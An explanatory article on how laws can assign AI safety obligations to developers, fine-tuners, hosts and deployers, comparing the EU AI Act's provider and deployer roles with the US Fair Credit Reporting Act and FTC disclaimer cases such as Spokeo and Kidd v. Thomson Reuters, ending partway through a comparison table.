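# Assigning AI safety obligations by function across the model value chain

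## Who does what in the model value chain

The AI value chain is the series of organisations between the training of an AI model and the people its output affects. It often starts with a foundation model, which a developer trains on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Other firms then alter the model, host it, build it into products and use those products. Lawmakers have to decide which safety duties each organisation owes. One method is the functional definition, a legal definition that covers an actor because of what it does, whatever it calls itself.

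Older AI products seldom raised the question of who does what. A system for a single task, such as flagging card fraud, typically came out of one tightly integrated process, from choosing the data to finishing the model, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025). General-purpose models spread that work over more firms with more specialised roles. The boundaries between those firms are often unclear, which makes oversight more expensive.

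In a simple example, Firm A trains a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and releases it as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the parameters and run or change the model. Firm B downloads the model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on a much smaller dataset) to rank job applicants, and sells the result as a recruitment tool. Employer C buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview.

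### From training to the job applicant

Firm A has suppliers of its own. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) starts its map of the chain with the companies that provide computing power, such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and those that provide training data, such as Scale AI.

A chooses the training data, decides what the model should learn to refuse and sets the terms of release. It also knows more than anyone else about where the model fails. But Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers do not know how others will use their models. If A kept the model on its own servers and sold access through an API, a channel through which customers' software sends requests, it could watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once the weights are public, A can see little of what others do to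 them and can do little to stop it.

Hosts sit between A and B and make models available to other firms. They include hubs such as Hugging Face and cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock. A hub can remove a model from its catalogue, but it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. The size of the catalogue also limits what a hub can know about each model. Williams and colleagues put Hugging Face's catalogue at over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

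Firm B controls the fine-tuning data, the product's design and how it sells the product. Davidson and colleagues (2023), whose results Williams and colleagues summarise, found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Most of the post-training techniques they studied raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. B can also weaken the model's safety training without noticing, because even fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can have this effect (Qi and colleagues, 2023). For example, B might teach the model to read CVs and at the same time loosen refusals that A had built in, and it would find out only by testing for something unrelated to recruitment. Because B has the weights, it is better placed to investigate than a customer with only API access, but it still has only partial knowledge of how A made the model.

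B is an integrator as well as a fine-tuner because it builds the model into a product. Another firm might integrate A's model without changing its parameters, by connecting it to an employer's database of job applications and writing its instructions.

Employer C controls the applications that go in, the people who check the rankings and the decision that comes out. Organisations in C's position have the fullest understanding of the use, and so of what a failure would mean, in the view of Reed and colleagues. Yet C may have no idea of weaknesses that A or B found long before. (Reed and colleagues call a firm like B a "deployer" and C a "user". EU law keeps the word "deployer" for C.)

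The applicant, at the far end of the chain, had no part in any of this and may not know that software produced the ranking. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that people subject to AI bear the harm from incidents, while the organisations that provide or deploy it are the ones able to prevent them. Unlike A, B and C, however, the applicant knows whether the tool has got their own career right.

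Nobody along the chain sees all of it. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why the organisation that uses a system may never hear of its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons, or may not realise they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when parts are combined. For example, A's model might occasionally misread foreign qualifications and B's hiring records might be skewed towards familiar universities, but the problem would appear only when C received a batch of applications from abroad.

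### What a safety obligation looks like

A safety obligation is a legal duty to do something that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe. The usual ones are risk assessment, testing, documentation, safeguards, human oversight and incident reporting.

Risk assessment means working out in advance what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A might consider whether its model could help someone break into computer systems, and B whether its rankings disadvantage women or older applicants. Testing then checks whether those failures occur. Some tests need direct access to the model or its training data, and the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns those to the developer. Firms further down the chain should use the information they receive and request more when they need it.

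Firms pass the results along the chain through documentation. When a new firm takes over responsibility for a system, the current text of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, generally requires the earlier firm to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

Safeguards are measures that stop or limit harmful output. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists examples for systems that might generate sexual images of people without their consent. These safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. Only A could clean the original training data, while B could add filters and C could restrict who has an account.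 Developers increasingly combine safeguards from different stages so that the failure of one does less damage, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

Human oversight lets a person question or overrule an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Assigning it to a junior recruiter who is not allowed to depart from the system's ranking of candidates would not satisfy this rule.

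The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, a term that covers deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A tool that unlawfully marked down women could fall into the last category. C would then have to inform B immediately, followed by any importer or distributor and the authorities. The public need not be told, because the duty to report serious incidents is owed only to the authorities.

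Voluntary disclosure does not fill that gap, at least in company filings. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved filed with the US securities regulator before and after each one. In half the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. These filings are written for investors, so companies may have disclosed incidents elsewhere. Still, there is little reason in these figures to expect full reporting where the law doesn't require it.

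### Three ways for a law to choose its subjects

A law that imposes any of these duties has to specify who owes them. When firms divide the duties among themselves, they do not always do it well. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), software providers in some settings have shifted risk management onto end users, which makes it less effective when those users lack practical control.

Lawmakers can assign obligations according to how an actor describes itself and its product, what it does, or how large it is. Relying on self-description gives firms certainty, because they can tell from their own paperwork whether the law covers them. Relying on conduct keeps the duty with the activity that creates the risk, however the firm labels itself. Size, whether in staff, revenue or spending, is easy to measure, and using it spares small firms the costs they can least afford.

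Suppose firm B has a dozen employees and markets its tool as a conversation aid for recruiters, with terms of service that forbid using it for hiring decisions. A law that relied on self-description would not cover B, nor would a law with a high size threshold. A law based on conduct would cover B because it supplies employers with rankings of applicants.

Statutes mix these methods. The EU AI Act defines its main roles by conduct, but whether a system counts as high-risk can depend on its intended purpose, which regulators determine from the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The Act also gives small and medium-sized firms some relief, which the Omnibus extended to somewhat larger ones.

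### Roles and dates under the EU AI Act

The Act's two basic roles are provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as one who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus changed neither definition.

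One product can have a provider of the model and a separate provider of the system, each with its own duties, as the law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, explains. Firm A is the model provider. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and the Commission's guidelines use training compute as the main indicator. The mark is 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) for a model that can generate language, images or audio, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text:

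6 × (70 × 10^9 parameters) × (240 × 10^9 tokens) ≈ 10^23 FLOP

Developers now train models of this size on far more than 240 billion tokens, so A easily meets the definition. A is exempt from some documentation duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and the model is not classed as posing systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Making the weights downloadable is not enough, because the licence must also allow use and distribution.

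Firm B provides a high-risk system, meaning one whose use makes it subject to the Act's fullest requirements. Mayer Brown reports that draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 put tools that filter and rank candidates in this class when their scores are the primary input to the decision. Before selling its tool, B will have to put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. B must also draw up a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the tool, among other duties listed in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Whether fine-tuning also makes B the provider of a new model is a separate question.

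Employer C is the deployer. It must arrange human oversight, follow B's instructions, monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them.

| Actor | Role under the Act | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for a model on the market before 2 August 2025 |
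| Firm B | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| Employer C | Deployer of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| Maker of an AI safety component for a regulated product, such as a medical device | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 August 2028 |

Other parts of the Act apply from different dates. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and 2 February 2025 as the date most of the prohibitions took effect. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026.

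The rules on high-risk systems were also due to start on 2 August 2026 for recruitment tools like B's, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The Commission has been able to fine model providers such as A since August 2026, while B and C, further down the chain, have another year before their high-risk duties begin.

If B lawfully sells the first unit of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives B a reason to launch early and change little. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

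### Credit reporting as an older chain

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970, also governs a chain. Furnishers, such as debt collectors and mortgage servicers, supply data about people. Consumer reporting agencies, such as credit bureaus, compile the data into consumer reports, and lenders, insurers, employers and landlords use those reports to decide whom to accept. *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011), a report by Federal Trade Commission staff, explains that the original duties fell almost entirely on the agencies. Users mainly had to give people certain notices, and furnishers had no duties until Congress added them in 1996. Much therefore depends on who counts as a consumer reporting agency. The definition is based on conduct and has drawn disputes for more than fifty years. Courts have also considered what counts as a consumer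 report, including whether a name and address do. The staff's view is that they generally do not unless someone uses them to decide eligibility. By 2011 the staff had written over 430 opinion letters on the Act, which some courts relied on and others rejected.

This history helps with wording a definition, judging a disclaimer or proving a violation, but much less with testing a foundation model. The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates who may see information about people, how accurate it must be and how they can correct it. It does not deal with dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities or to help someone acquire a biological weapon. A person who finds a mistake in a consumer report can dispute it, and the agency then has 30 days to investigate. Someone harmed by an attacker who used A's model may not appear in any file, and A cannot correct the copies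 of its weights that strangers have already downloaded.

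## Writing a definition that turns on conduct

Most duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act fall on consumer reporting agencies, and a firm becomes one through what it does. The U.S. Code's *15 USC 1681a* defines the term in a single long sentence with five main elements. A consumer reporting agency is any person that:

1. for fees or dues, or on a cooperative nonprofit basis,
2. regularly engages, wholly or partly,
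3. in assembling or evaluating information on consumers
4. for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports
5. to third parties.

The firm must also use some means of interstate commerce, which excludes hardly any firms. The definition applies whether or not the firm has a licence or considers itself a credit bureau.

Two documents from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) apply these elements to actual businesses. The Commission published a commentary in 1990, and its staff replaced it in 2011 with a summary of their own interpretations. Neither document has the force of law.

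### Who is a consumer reporting agency

The payment element covers more than sales. In a loan exchange, consumer finance companies share information about their borrowers and can look up what a new applicant already owes. Members don't sell the information, but the FTC's *Commentary on the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1990) treated these exchanges as agencies because they were cooperatives. A lender that sends an applicant's details to a credit bureau for checking is not an agency, because it pays the bureau rather than being paid.

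A business that answers a single enquiry about a former employee does not act "regularly". But reporting on people does not have to be a firm's main business, because the definition covers anyone who does it "in whole or in part". The FTC staff's 2011 summary therefore includes a private investigator who compiles court documents for employers.

Staff read "assembling" as gathering or bringing together information, and "evaluating" as making a judgment about it. Doing either is enough to meet the definition. A company is assembling if its researchers collect criminal records and send them to head office, which turns them into reports for employers. A courier that delivers the same records without knowing or keeping their contents is not assembling, even if the recipient uses them to decide whether to insure someone.

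The purpose element excludes firms that pass information on for other reasons. A lender that sends a borrower's credit report to a loan servicer, debt collector or potential guarantor to complete or manage the loan does not become a consumer reporting agency. In 1990 the FTC called some of these firms "joint users" of a report. In 2011 FTC staff dropped the term, which does not appear in the Act and fit less well as transactions came to involve more intermediaries. They reached the same result from the word "purpose".

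A lender isn't supplying a third party when it shows an applicant a report about them or combines several credit reports for its own use. Staff also excluded the Office of Personnel Management, because the files it sends on federal employees go to other parts of the same government.

State motor vehicle departments fit the wording well because they regularly supply driving records to insurers for a fee. In 1973 the FTC decided that this made them agencies, mainly so that drivers would be notified when an insurer acted on their record, and the 1990 commentary kept that view. In 2011, FTC staff thought the consequences absurd: journalists would be unable to obtain public records, departments would have to suppress accurate entries more than seven years old, and police officers who supplied information would take on the duties of furnishers. The FTC had never enforced the Act against such a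 department, and staff put these departments outside the definition without changing its wording. An express exemption for public records would have been safer, because a court does not have to follow the staff's view.

### What counts as a consumer report

A consumer report is a communication by a consumer reporting agency that passes two tests. First, it must bear on a person's credit, character, reputation, personal traits or way of life. Second, it must be "used or expected to be used or collected", at least partly, as a factor in deciding whether someone is eligible for personal credit or insurance, a job, or another purpose that the Act authorises, such as renting a home.

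The list of characteristics excludes little, since it covers driving records, evictions and educational qualifications as well as debts. The purpose test excludes more. For example, a list of someone's past addresses is not a consumer report if a client uses it only to find an uninsured driver. A telephone directory isn't one either. But a list of only names and addresses can be a series of consumer reports if its compiler chose the names by a credit criterion, such as having an active account updated in the past six months.

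The Act also excludes reports about the supplier's own dealings with a person. A former employer who describes an applicant's work to a new employer is not making a consumer report, but a screening company that gets the same description from the former employer and passes it on is making one, because the experience was not its own. Whether the Act applies to a piece of information can therefore change as the information moves along the chain.

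Technology has moved this boundary too. In 1990 the FTC thought that a list of how well people paid their bills, if it identified them only by a code such as a Social Security number, was not a consumer report until someone decoded it. By 2011 so much personal data was publicly available that staff no longer thought such codes hid people's identities. They asked whether information could "reasonably be linked to the consumer", a test that can still work as methods of identifying people improve.

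### Two circles in the definitions

Each definition depends on the other. An agency is a firm that supplies consumer reports, and a consumer report is something an agency communicates. A new data company could therefore argue that its files are not consumer reports because it is not an agency, and that it is not an agency because its files are not consumer reports.

Both FTC documents call the terms "mutually dependent" and direct readers to interpret them together. Their examples suggest starting with the information, regardless of who supplies it. If it bears on one of the seven characteristics and serves an eligibility decision, the next question is whether the firm regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply it to others. A firm that does so meets both definitions. It meets neither if everything it supplies fails one of the tests for a report or falls under an exclusion.

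The definition of a consumer report is circular in a second way. An agency may supply consumer reports only for purposes on a statutory list, and the same list helps define what a consumer report is. If only the customer's actual use counted, a file obtained for a forbidden purpose would not be a consumer report, and the prohibition would never apply.

The federal appeals court in Atlanta faced this problem in *Yang v. Government Employees Insurance Company* (Hatchett, 1998). James Yang made a claim against the insurer, GEICO, after a collision with one of its policyholders. GEICO suspected fraud and obtained a report on Yang from Equifax, a credit bureau. The report listed his addresses, his employers and the firms that had recently asked about his credit, four out of five of which were collection agencies. The Act does not permit obtaining a consumer report to check an insurance claim.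 The trial court held that the document was therefore not a consumer report and that GEICO had not broken the Act.

The appeals court reversed. It read "used", "expected to be used" and "collected" as three separate tests and held that meeting any one of them is enough. GEICO's use did not qualify, but Equifax had compiled the information for credit decisions and expected customers to use it for them. The Yangs had evidence of this in Equifax's reference guide, which described these reports as a help in judging risk and warned that the Act covered them. An earlier decision by the same court had looked only at the final use, but in that case an investigator had prepared the report for an insurance claim, so all three tests led to the same result.

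Hatchett cited decisions from three other appeals courts in support. In one, *Ippolito v. WNS, Inc.*, Manion (1988) warned that the "circular definition" would make the limits on sharing reports meaningless if courts looked only at why a customer requested a report.

*Yang* addresses only the second circle, because the court had no doubt that Equifax was an agency. When a firm denies being one, the dispute is usually about the purpose element. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that a firm must specifically intend to furnish consumer reports to count as an agency. Wu, Mancini and colleagues (2023), of the National Consumer Law Center, list this among the decisions that have read the Act more narrowly than its plain wording. They asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over most rulemaking under the Act in 2011, to cover data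 brokers that know or have reason to believe that clients use their data for the Act's purposes, as well as data first collected for consumer reports and later sold for something else.

The second of these proposals follows *Yang* closely. The first is a bigger change, because it would test what the firm had reason to know instead of what it intended. An intent test protects a supplier whose customers misuse its product, but it requires a regulator to prove what the firm intended, which is harder if the firm avoids writing down its purposes.

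Under the FTC's interpretation, a report that would not otherwise be a consumer report does not become one because of how a customer uses it, provided the supplier took reasonable steps to prevent that use and neither knew of it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. In 1990 the Commission suggested that a supplier might show this by requiring customers to certify that they would not use the report for the Act's purposes. In 2011, FTC staff added auditing customers and taking action against those that violated their certifications. The 2011 version is the better model for a drafter because a certification alone is weak evidence of how customers behave.

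### Resellers, suppliers and firms with several roles

Mortgage lenders often want one report that combines the files of all three large credit bureaus. In 1997 Capitol Federal Savings, a lender in Kansas, asked the FTC who would be a consumer reporting agency if the lender arranged such a report. The staff's answer, reproduced in FindLaw's *FTC Staff Opinion Letter* (2008), depended on who merged the files. An intermediary that collected the three files, removed duplicates and sold the lender the result would be a consumer reporting agency. If the lender bought software and merged the files for its own use, neither the lender nor the software company would be one.

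The intermediary in this example creates none of the underlying information, but it is still an agency because bringing the files together counts as assembling. The FTC took this view in cases against resellers in the early 1990s, and a 1999 consent order required a seller of merged reports to comply with an agency's duties.

The U.S. Code now has a separate definition for these firms. A reseller is a consumer reporting agency that merges information from other agencies' databases for third parties and keeps no database of its own for producing new reports. Resellers are still agencies, but some of their duties differ, such as those for investigating disputes. The same approach could suit firms that alter other people's models. A law can regulate these firms and adjust their duties instead of imposing all of them or none.

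The definition of reseller applies only "to the extent of such activities", so a company can be a reseller for one product and an ordinary agency for another. The data broker ChoicePoint, for example, was an agency that also resold reports from Equifax. A debt collector is a user when it obtains a report to help collect a debt, and a furnisher when it tells a credit bureau about the debt. It may also become an agency if it regularly gives others information that goes beyond its own dealings with debtors, for use in eligibility decisions. A regulator therefore has to ask what a firm was doing in a particular transaction, and a firm with several roles has to comply with the rules for each.

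A definition aimed at the middle of a chain can miss companies earlier in it, such as furnishers. A bank that reports its own customer's late payment is describing its own dealings, so its message is not a consumer report. For 26 years the Act placed no accuracy duties on the bank, even though an error in a consumer report might be the bank's. Congress addressed this in 1996 by giving furnishers separate duties to report accurately and handle disputes, without changing the definition of agency. The FTC's *Notices of Rights and Duties* followed the same division, with separate notices for consumers, furnishers and users.

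A foundation model developer is in a similar position to the bank. It supplies a model that another firm turns into a product, and any flaw in the model can pass down the chain. A definition written for the firm in the middle will not cover the developer.

### A draft definition for fine-tuners

Firm B, which sells its applicant-ranking tool as a conversation aid and forbids its use in hiring, is a good test for a new definition. A drafter who copied the American one might start with this:

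> A regulated fine-tuner is any person that, for fees or on a cooperative nonprofit basis, regularly further trains or otherwise alters models that others first developed, in order to supply hiring models to third parties.

"Hiring model" needs its own definition. It could mean any model whose output bears on a person's suitability for work, if someone uses it for employment decisions, expects others to do so, or trained it for that purpose. This wording keeps the three alternatives from *Yang* and avoids the first circularity because it does not mention who supplies the model.

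| Element | Does the first draft cover firm B? | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Yes, because B sells its tool | Cover free releases too |
| Regularly | Doubtful, because B altered one model once | Make one supplied model enough |
| Altering a model | Yes, because B trained it further | Exclude changes of file format that leave behaviour the same |
| Purpose | Open to dispute, because B forbids use in hiring | Ask what B knows or should reasonably expect |
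| Third parties | Yes, because its customers are separate companies | Say whether companies in the same group count |

"Regularly" is the worst fit. A credit bureau prepares a new report for each person, so how often it does so is a fair guide to how many people it affects, but a fine-tuner can train a model once and sell copies for years. If B's only model ranked applicants for 500 employers, it could affect far more people than a private investigator who checks two applicants a week, even though only the investigator acts "regularly".

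Payment also matters less for models than for credit files. A company might publish a fine-tuned hiring model for free to attract consulting customers, and applicants would face the same errors as if it had sold the model. But a definition with no payment element would also cover students who upload a class project. Requiring people to be acting in the course of a business or a cooperative project would exclude most of these students.

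These repairs lead to a second draft:

> A regulated fine-tuner is any person that, in the course of a business or cooperative project, further trains or otherwise alters a model first developed by someone else and supplies the result, alone or in a product, to at least one recipient outside its corporate group. This definition applies only if the person knows or should reasonably expect that recipients will use the result to help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. It applies whether or not the person charges. Converting a model's file format without changing its behaviour is not altering it.

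B is now covered. It trained the model to read CVs, the product ranks applicants, and its customers are recruiters, so it should expect them to use the rankings regardless of its terms. A firm that fine-tunes a model to summarise long documents would not be covered just because one customer tried it on job applications. It would be covered if it learned that many customers were doing this and kept supplying them.

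The draft deliberately excludes some other firms. Firm A is excluded because it is the original developer of its model. An integrator that connects an unaltered model to a database of applications is also excluded, although its product might produce the same ranking. An employer that fine-tunes a model only for its own recruitment is excluded for the same reason as the lender that merges credit files for itself. All three can harm applicants, so a statute would need further definitions for developers, integrators and users. Broadening this definition to cover them all would hide the differences in what each can do.

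Under the expectation test, small firms may find it hard to judge what a regulator will later consider reasonable. Worked examples like those of the FTC would help, but they would need updating, as the reversals on motor vehicle departments and coded lists show.

### Name and conduct in the EU definition of provider

The EU AI Act defines a provider by both conduct (developing a system or model and supplying it) and label (the firm's own name or trademark).

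"Develops" covers B, which turned A's model into a recruitment system. "Has one developed" also covers a company that writes the specification, pays a contractor to build the tool and sells it under its own brand. The contractor is not the provider if only the client puts its name on the product and sells it, even if the contractor did all the technical work. The draft for fine-tuners, however, would cover the contractor if it altered the model and delivered it to a client it expected to use or sell the model for hiring.

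The market element refers to the first supply in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, so a dealer that resells B's tool unchanged and under B's name is a distributor, with lighter duties. "Puts into service" also covers a system that a company builds for its own use. An employer that developed a hiring tool under its own name and used it only on its own applicants would be both provider and deployer, whereas the American lender that merges files for itself is outside the definition of agency. This part of the EU definition applies to systems, not models, so it does not by itself cover a developer that keeps a model in-house.

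The EU definition has no equivalent of "regularly", and a single system is enough to make its maker a provider, even if the system is free. The definition also doesn't depend on the system's purpose. B is a provider whether its tool ranks applicants or recommends films. The intended purpose matters later, when deciding whether the system is high-risk. This order avoids the circularity in the American approach, because nobody has to classify the product before knowing whether its maker is a provider.

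The name-or-trademark element depends on whether a firm brands a product, not on how it describes its legal role. B could not escape the definition by writing "we are not a provider" in its terms while selling the tool under its own brand. Branding is also easy to prove, because a regulator can read the name on the product without first working out which of several companies trained what. It also tells customers whom to contact. The American Act is less helpful here. When Capitol Federal Savings asked whose name should appear on a merged report it gave to a consumer, staff replied that the Act did not address the question, according to FindLaw's copy of the letter.

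But the brand on a product doesn't reliably show who understands it. A recruitment agency that commissions a tool and puts its logo on it may know nothing about the training data, yet the agency is the provider and the contractor that chose the data is not. Someone could also publish an altered model from a throwaway account. It is unclear whether an invented username would count as the person's "own name", and it would do little to help a regulator find them.

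Both weaknesses arise because the definition requires a provider to sell the model under its own name. A drafter could instead cover anyone who either alters and supplies a model or sells it under their own name. The contractor and the recruitment agency would then both have duties, and the statute would have to divide the work between them.

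## Judging whether a disclaimer changes who is regulated

A disclaimer states that an actor does not play a regulated role, or that its product is not for a regulated use. A disclaimer about role, such as "We are not a consumer reporting agency," should make no difference under a definition based on conduct, because it is a legal conclusion and does not change what the firm does. A disclaimer about use, such as "Do not use our reports to choose employees," may change how customers behave, so it can be evidence of what the firm intends or should expect.

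Firms that sell information about people often make both statements at once, and the FTC has challenged several of them since 2012. Eightfold, which sells AI recruitment software, now makes the same argument, denying that it is a consumer reporting agency.

### Disclaimers that did not persuade the FTC

The company Spokeo compiled profiles of individuals from social networks, data brokers and other sources. A profile could include a person's address, age range, marital status, religion and hobbies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction and Other Relief* (2012), filed on the FTC's behalf, Spokeo had supplied these profiles for hiring decisions since at least 2008. It bought thousands of advertising keywords, including terms for employment background checks. It gave recruiters a tab on its home page, encouraged them to "Explore Beyond the Resume",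 and offered special subscriptions to human resources staff.

In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms of service to state that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that people could not use its website for purposes covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. But the government alleged that Spokeo neither cut off the recruiters who had already signed up nor made sure they stopped using profiles for hiring.

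Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the case, which the FTC described as its first about selling internet and social media data for employment screening. The company had claimed that it did not create its own content, have access to private data or offer credit reports, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. PIRG, a consumer group, replied in *Spokeo to pay $800,000 in FTC settlement* that Spokeo had intended to sell profiles, and that the profiles were consumer reports regardless of its disclosures.

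The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulation for Entry of Consent Decree and Order for Civil Penalties, Injunction* (2012) ended the case without a ruling on any issue of law or fact, and Spokeo admitted only the facts that gave the court jurisdiction. The order required Spokeo to keep records of its customers' purposes only "if operating as a consumer reporting agency", which implies that the company could sell profiles without being covered by the Act if it changed its business.

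In January 2013 the FTC announced its first case under the Act involving mobile apps, against Filiquarian Publishing, which sold 99-cent apps for searching criminal records in particular states. In one advertisement, Filiquarian asked "Are you hiring somebody" and recommended the Texas app for checking whether that person had a record. But its apps and website carried a notice that the reports did not comply with the Act and were not for screening people for jobs, insurance or loans. FTC staff explained in *Background screening reports and the FCRA* that the notice carried little weight, especially because the advertisements urged customers to do the opposite.

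Filiquarian, its owner and a related company that supplied the records accepted an order meant to ensure they complied in future. They might have foreseen the case, because the year before, the FTC had publicly warned the developers of six other apps that a disclaimer would not protect them if they had reason to believe that customers used their reports for hiring.

The government sued another background-report company, MyLife.com, in 2020, and a settlement was announced in December 2021. According to the National Law Review's *The Stark Line Between A Website and Consumer Reporting Agency*, the government alleged that MyLife promoted its reports for judging applicants for jobs, loans and housing, used the slogan "Reputation is more important than credit", and gave access to anyone who paid for a subscription. The article, written by a law firm, advises companies to correct their marketing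 and also to find out and confirm how each customer will use the reports.

In 2023 two related people-search companies, TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle FTC charges. Subscription Insider found a disclaimer in tiny print on Instant Checkmate's home page that September. In it, the company said that it did not provide consumer reports and that visitors could not use the information for decisions about credit, jobs, insurance or tenants. Visitors could start a search without accepting these terms. The FTC alleged that the companies had nevertheless advertised with search terms such as "best background check for landlords" and "pre-employment screening". Because Instant Checkmate had settled an earlier case under the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 2014, the FTC argued that the company knew the Act applied.

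The suppliers of TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate also had disclaimers, expressly declining to vouch for the accuracy of the records they sold. The FTC alleged that the two companies did nothing to check those records. Every firm in the chain had a statement that put the risk of error on someone else, and the people described in the records bore that risk.

The proposed order would require each company to review regularly how far it is operating as a consumer reporting agency. Regular review suits a functional definition because a new advertising campaign or group of customers can change a firm's status even if its product stays the same. The order needed a federal judge's approval, and the FTC's case page lists the matter as pending.

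These cases are good evidence of how the FTC interprets the Act, but weaker evidence of what the Act means. All four ended in settlements, and a firm may settle because a trial would cost more than the penalty. The account of MyLife comes from a complaint, which gives only the government's side. The cases were also fairly easy for the government, since each company had allegedly promoted the uses that would make it an agency. A firm whose marketing matches its disclaimer has a much better defence.

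### Why the ban counted in *Kidd*

Lindsey Kidd was the leading candidate for a job with Georgia's public health department in November 2014. The department searched for her on CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters platform that summarises court, vehicle, property and licensing records. The report wrongly showed a conviction for theft, and the department decided not to hire her. Kidd could not get the mistake corrected in time.

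Kidd sued Thomson Reuters for breaching the duties of a consumer reporting agency. The company replied that it was not an agency, because it prohibited customers from using CLEAR for employment checks or any other purpose covered by the Act. The trial court agreed without holding a trial, and the Second Circuit federal appeals court upheld that decision in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters Corp* (2019).

The appeals court read "purpose" in the definition as specific intent, so the firm must want its reports to serve as consumer reports. Kidd argued that the firm need only intend to sell a report that turned out to meet the definition. PIRG had made a similar argument about Spokeo. The court found no support for Kidd's reading in the wording and noted that appeals courts in Chicago and San Francisco had also required intent.

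Kidd warned that companies would then escape the Act by adding disclaimers to their contracts and advertisements. The judges answered that a "mere disclaimer" would not work, because intent depends on everything a firm does, and they cited the FTC's position on Filiquarian. Thomson Reuters had done far more than write a disclaimer, so this part of the opinion did not decide the case. Other courts may follow it but do not have to.

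The ban on regulated uses mattered as evidence of the company's purpose, and the company's controls made that evidence believable. Thomson Reuters marketed CLEAR for law enforcement, fraud prevention and identity checks, and trained its sales staff not to promote it for anything the Act covered. Applicants for an account had to state how they would use CLEAR. Employees reviewed the answers and referred doubtful ones to a committee that could reject the applicant. Successful applicants signed a contract containing the ban, reaffirmed it every two years and confirmed before each search that their purpose was allowed.

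Thomson Reuters also investigated reports of misuse. Customers ran 144 million searches between 2012 and 2016, and the company received reports that 46 of them, about one in three million, were for a prohibited purpose. It concluded that 12 did not involve misuse, required the users behind 24 to renew their promises, and closed the accounts behind the other 10.

That count covers only reported misuse, and rejected applicants often don't know which database an employer searched. If only one misuse in a thousand was reported, the remaining 34 cases would imply a true number of about 34,000. That would still be only about 0.02% of searches, which supports the court's view of what Thomson Reuters intended. It would also mean that tens of thousands of checks on people were made without the Act's protections.

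One Thomson Reuters advertisement suggested using CLEAR to "thoroughly investigate" employees, though a notice at the bottom of the same page prohibited using the data for employment decisions. The court addressed this in a footnote. A similar contradiction had counted heavily against Filiquarian, but Thomson Reuters could point to years of consistent practice.

The decision makes "specific intent" easier to prove than the phrase suggests. A jury may infer that a firm intended its information to be used as consumer reports if the firm knows that customers are making substantial use of it that way and does not take adequate steps to stop them, or if it does not adequately monitor how they use it. A regulator therefore doesn't need a document in which the firm admits its purpose, and a firm cannot protect itself by not finding out what its customers do with the information.

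### A five-step test

In *Fair Credit Reporting Act and Financial Privacy Update—2019*, Soukup, Stein and Bartholomew, whose law firm represented Thomson Reuters, list the measures that helped the company. These include contract terms, consistent marketing, checks on new subscribers, renewed promises, investigations and action against misuse. Together with the FTC's cases, these measures suggest five things to examine: the wording of the limit, the marketing, the known customers, the controls and the response to breaches. No court has adopted these as a formal test.

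The table applies them to three companies. The facts about Thomson Reuters were undisputed, while most of the information about Spokeo and Instant Checkmate comes from allegations.

| Step | Spokeo | Instant Checkmate | Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ban added to terms of service in 2010 | Ban in tiny print on the home page | Ban in the contract, repeated at each search |
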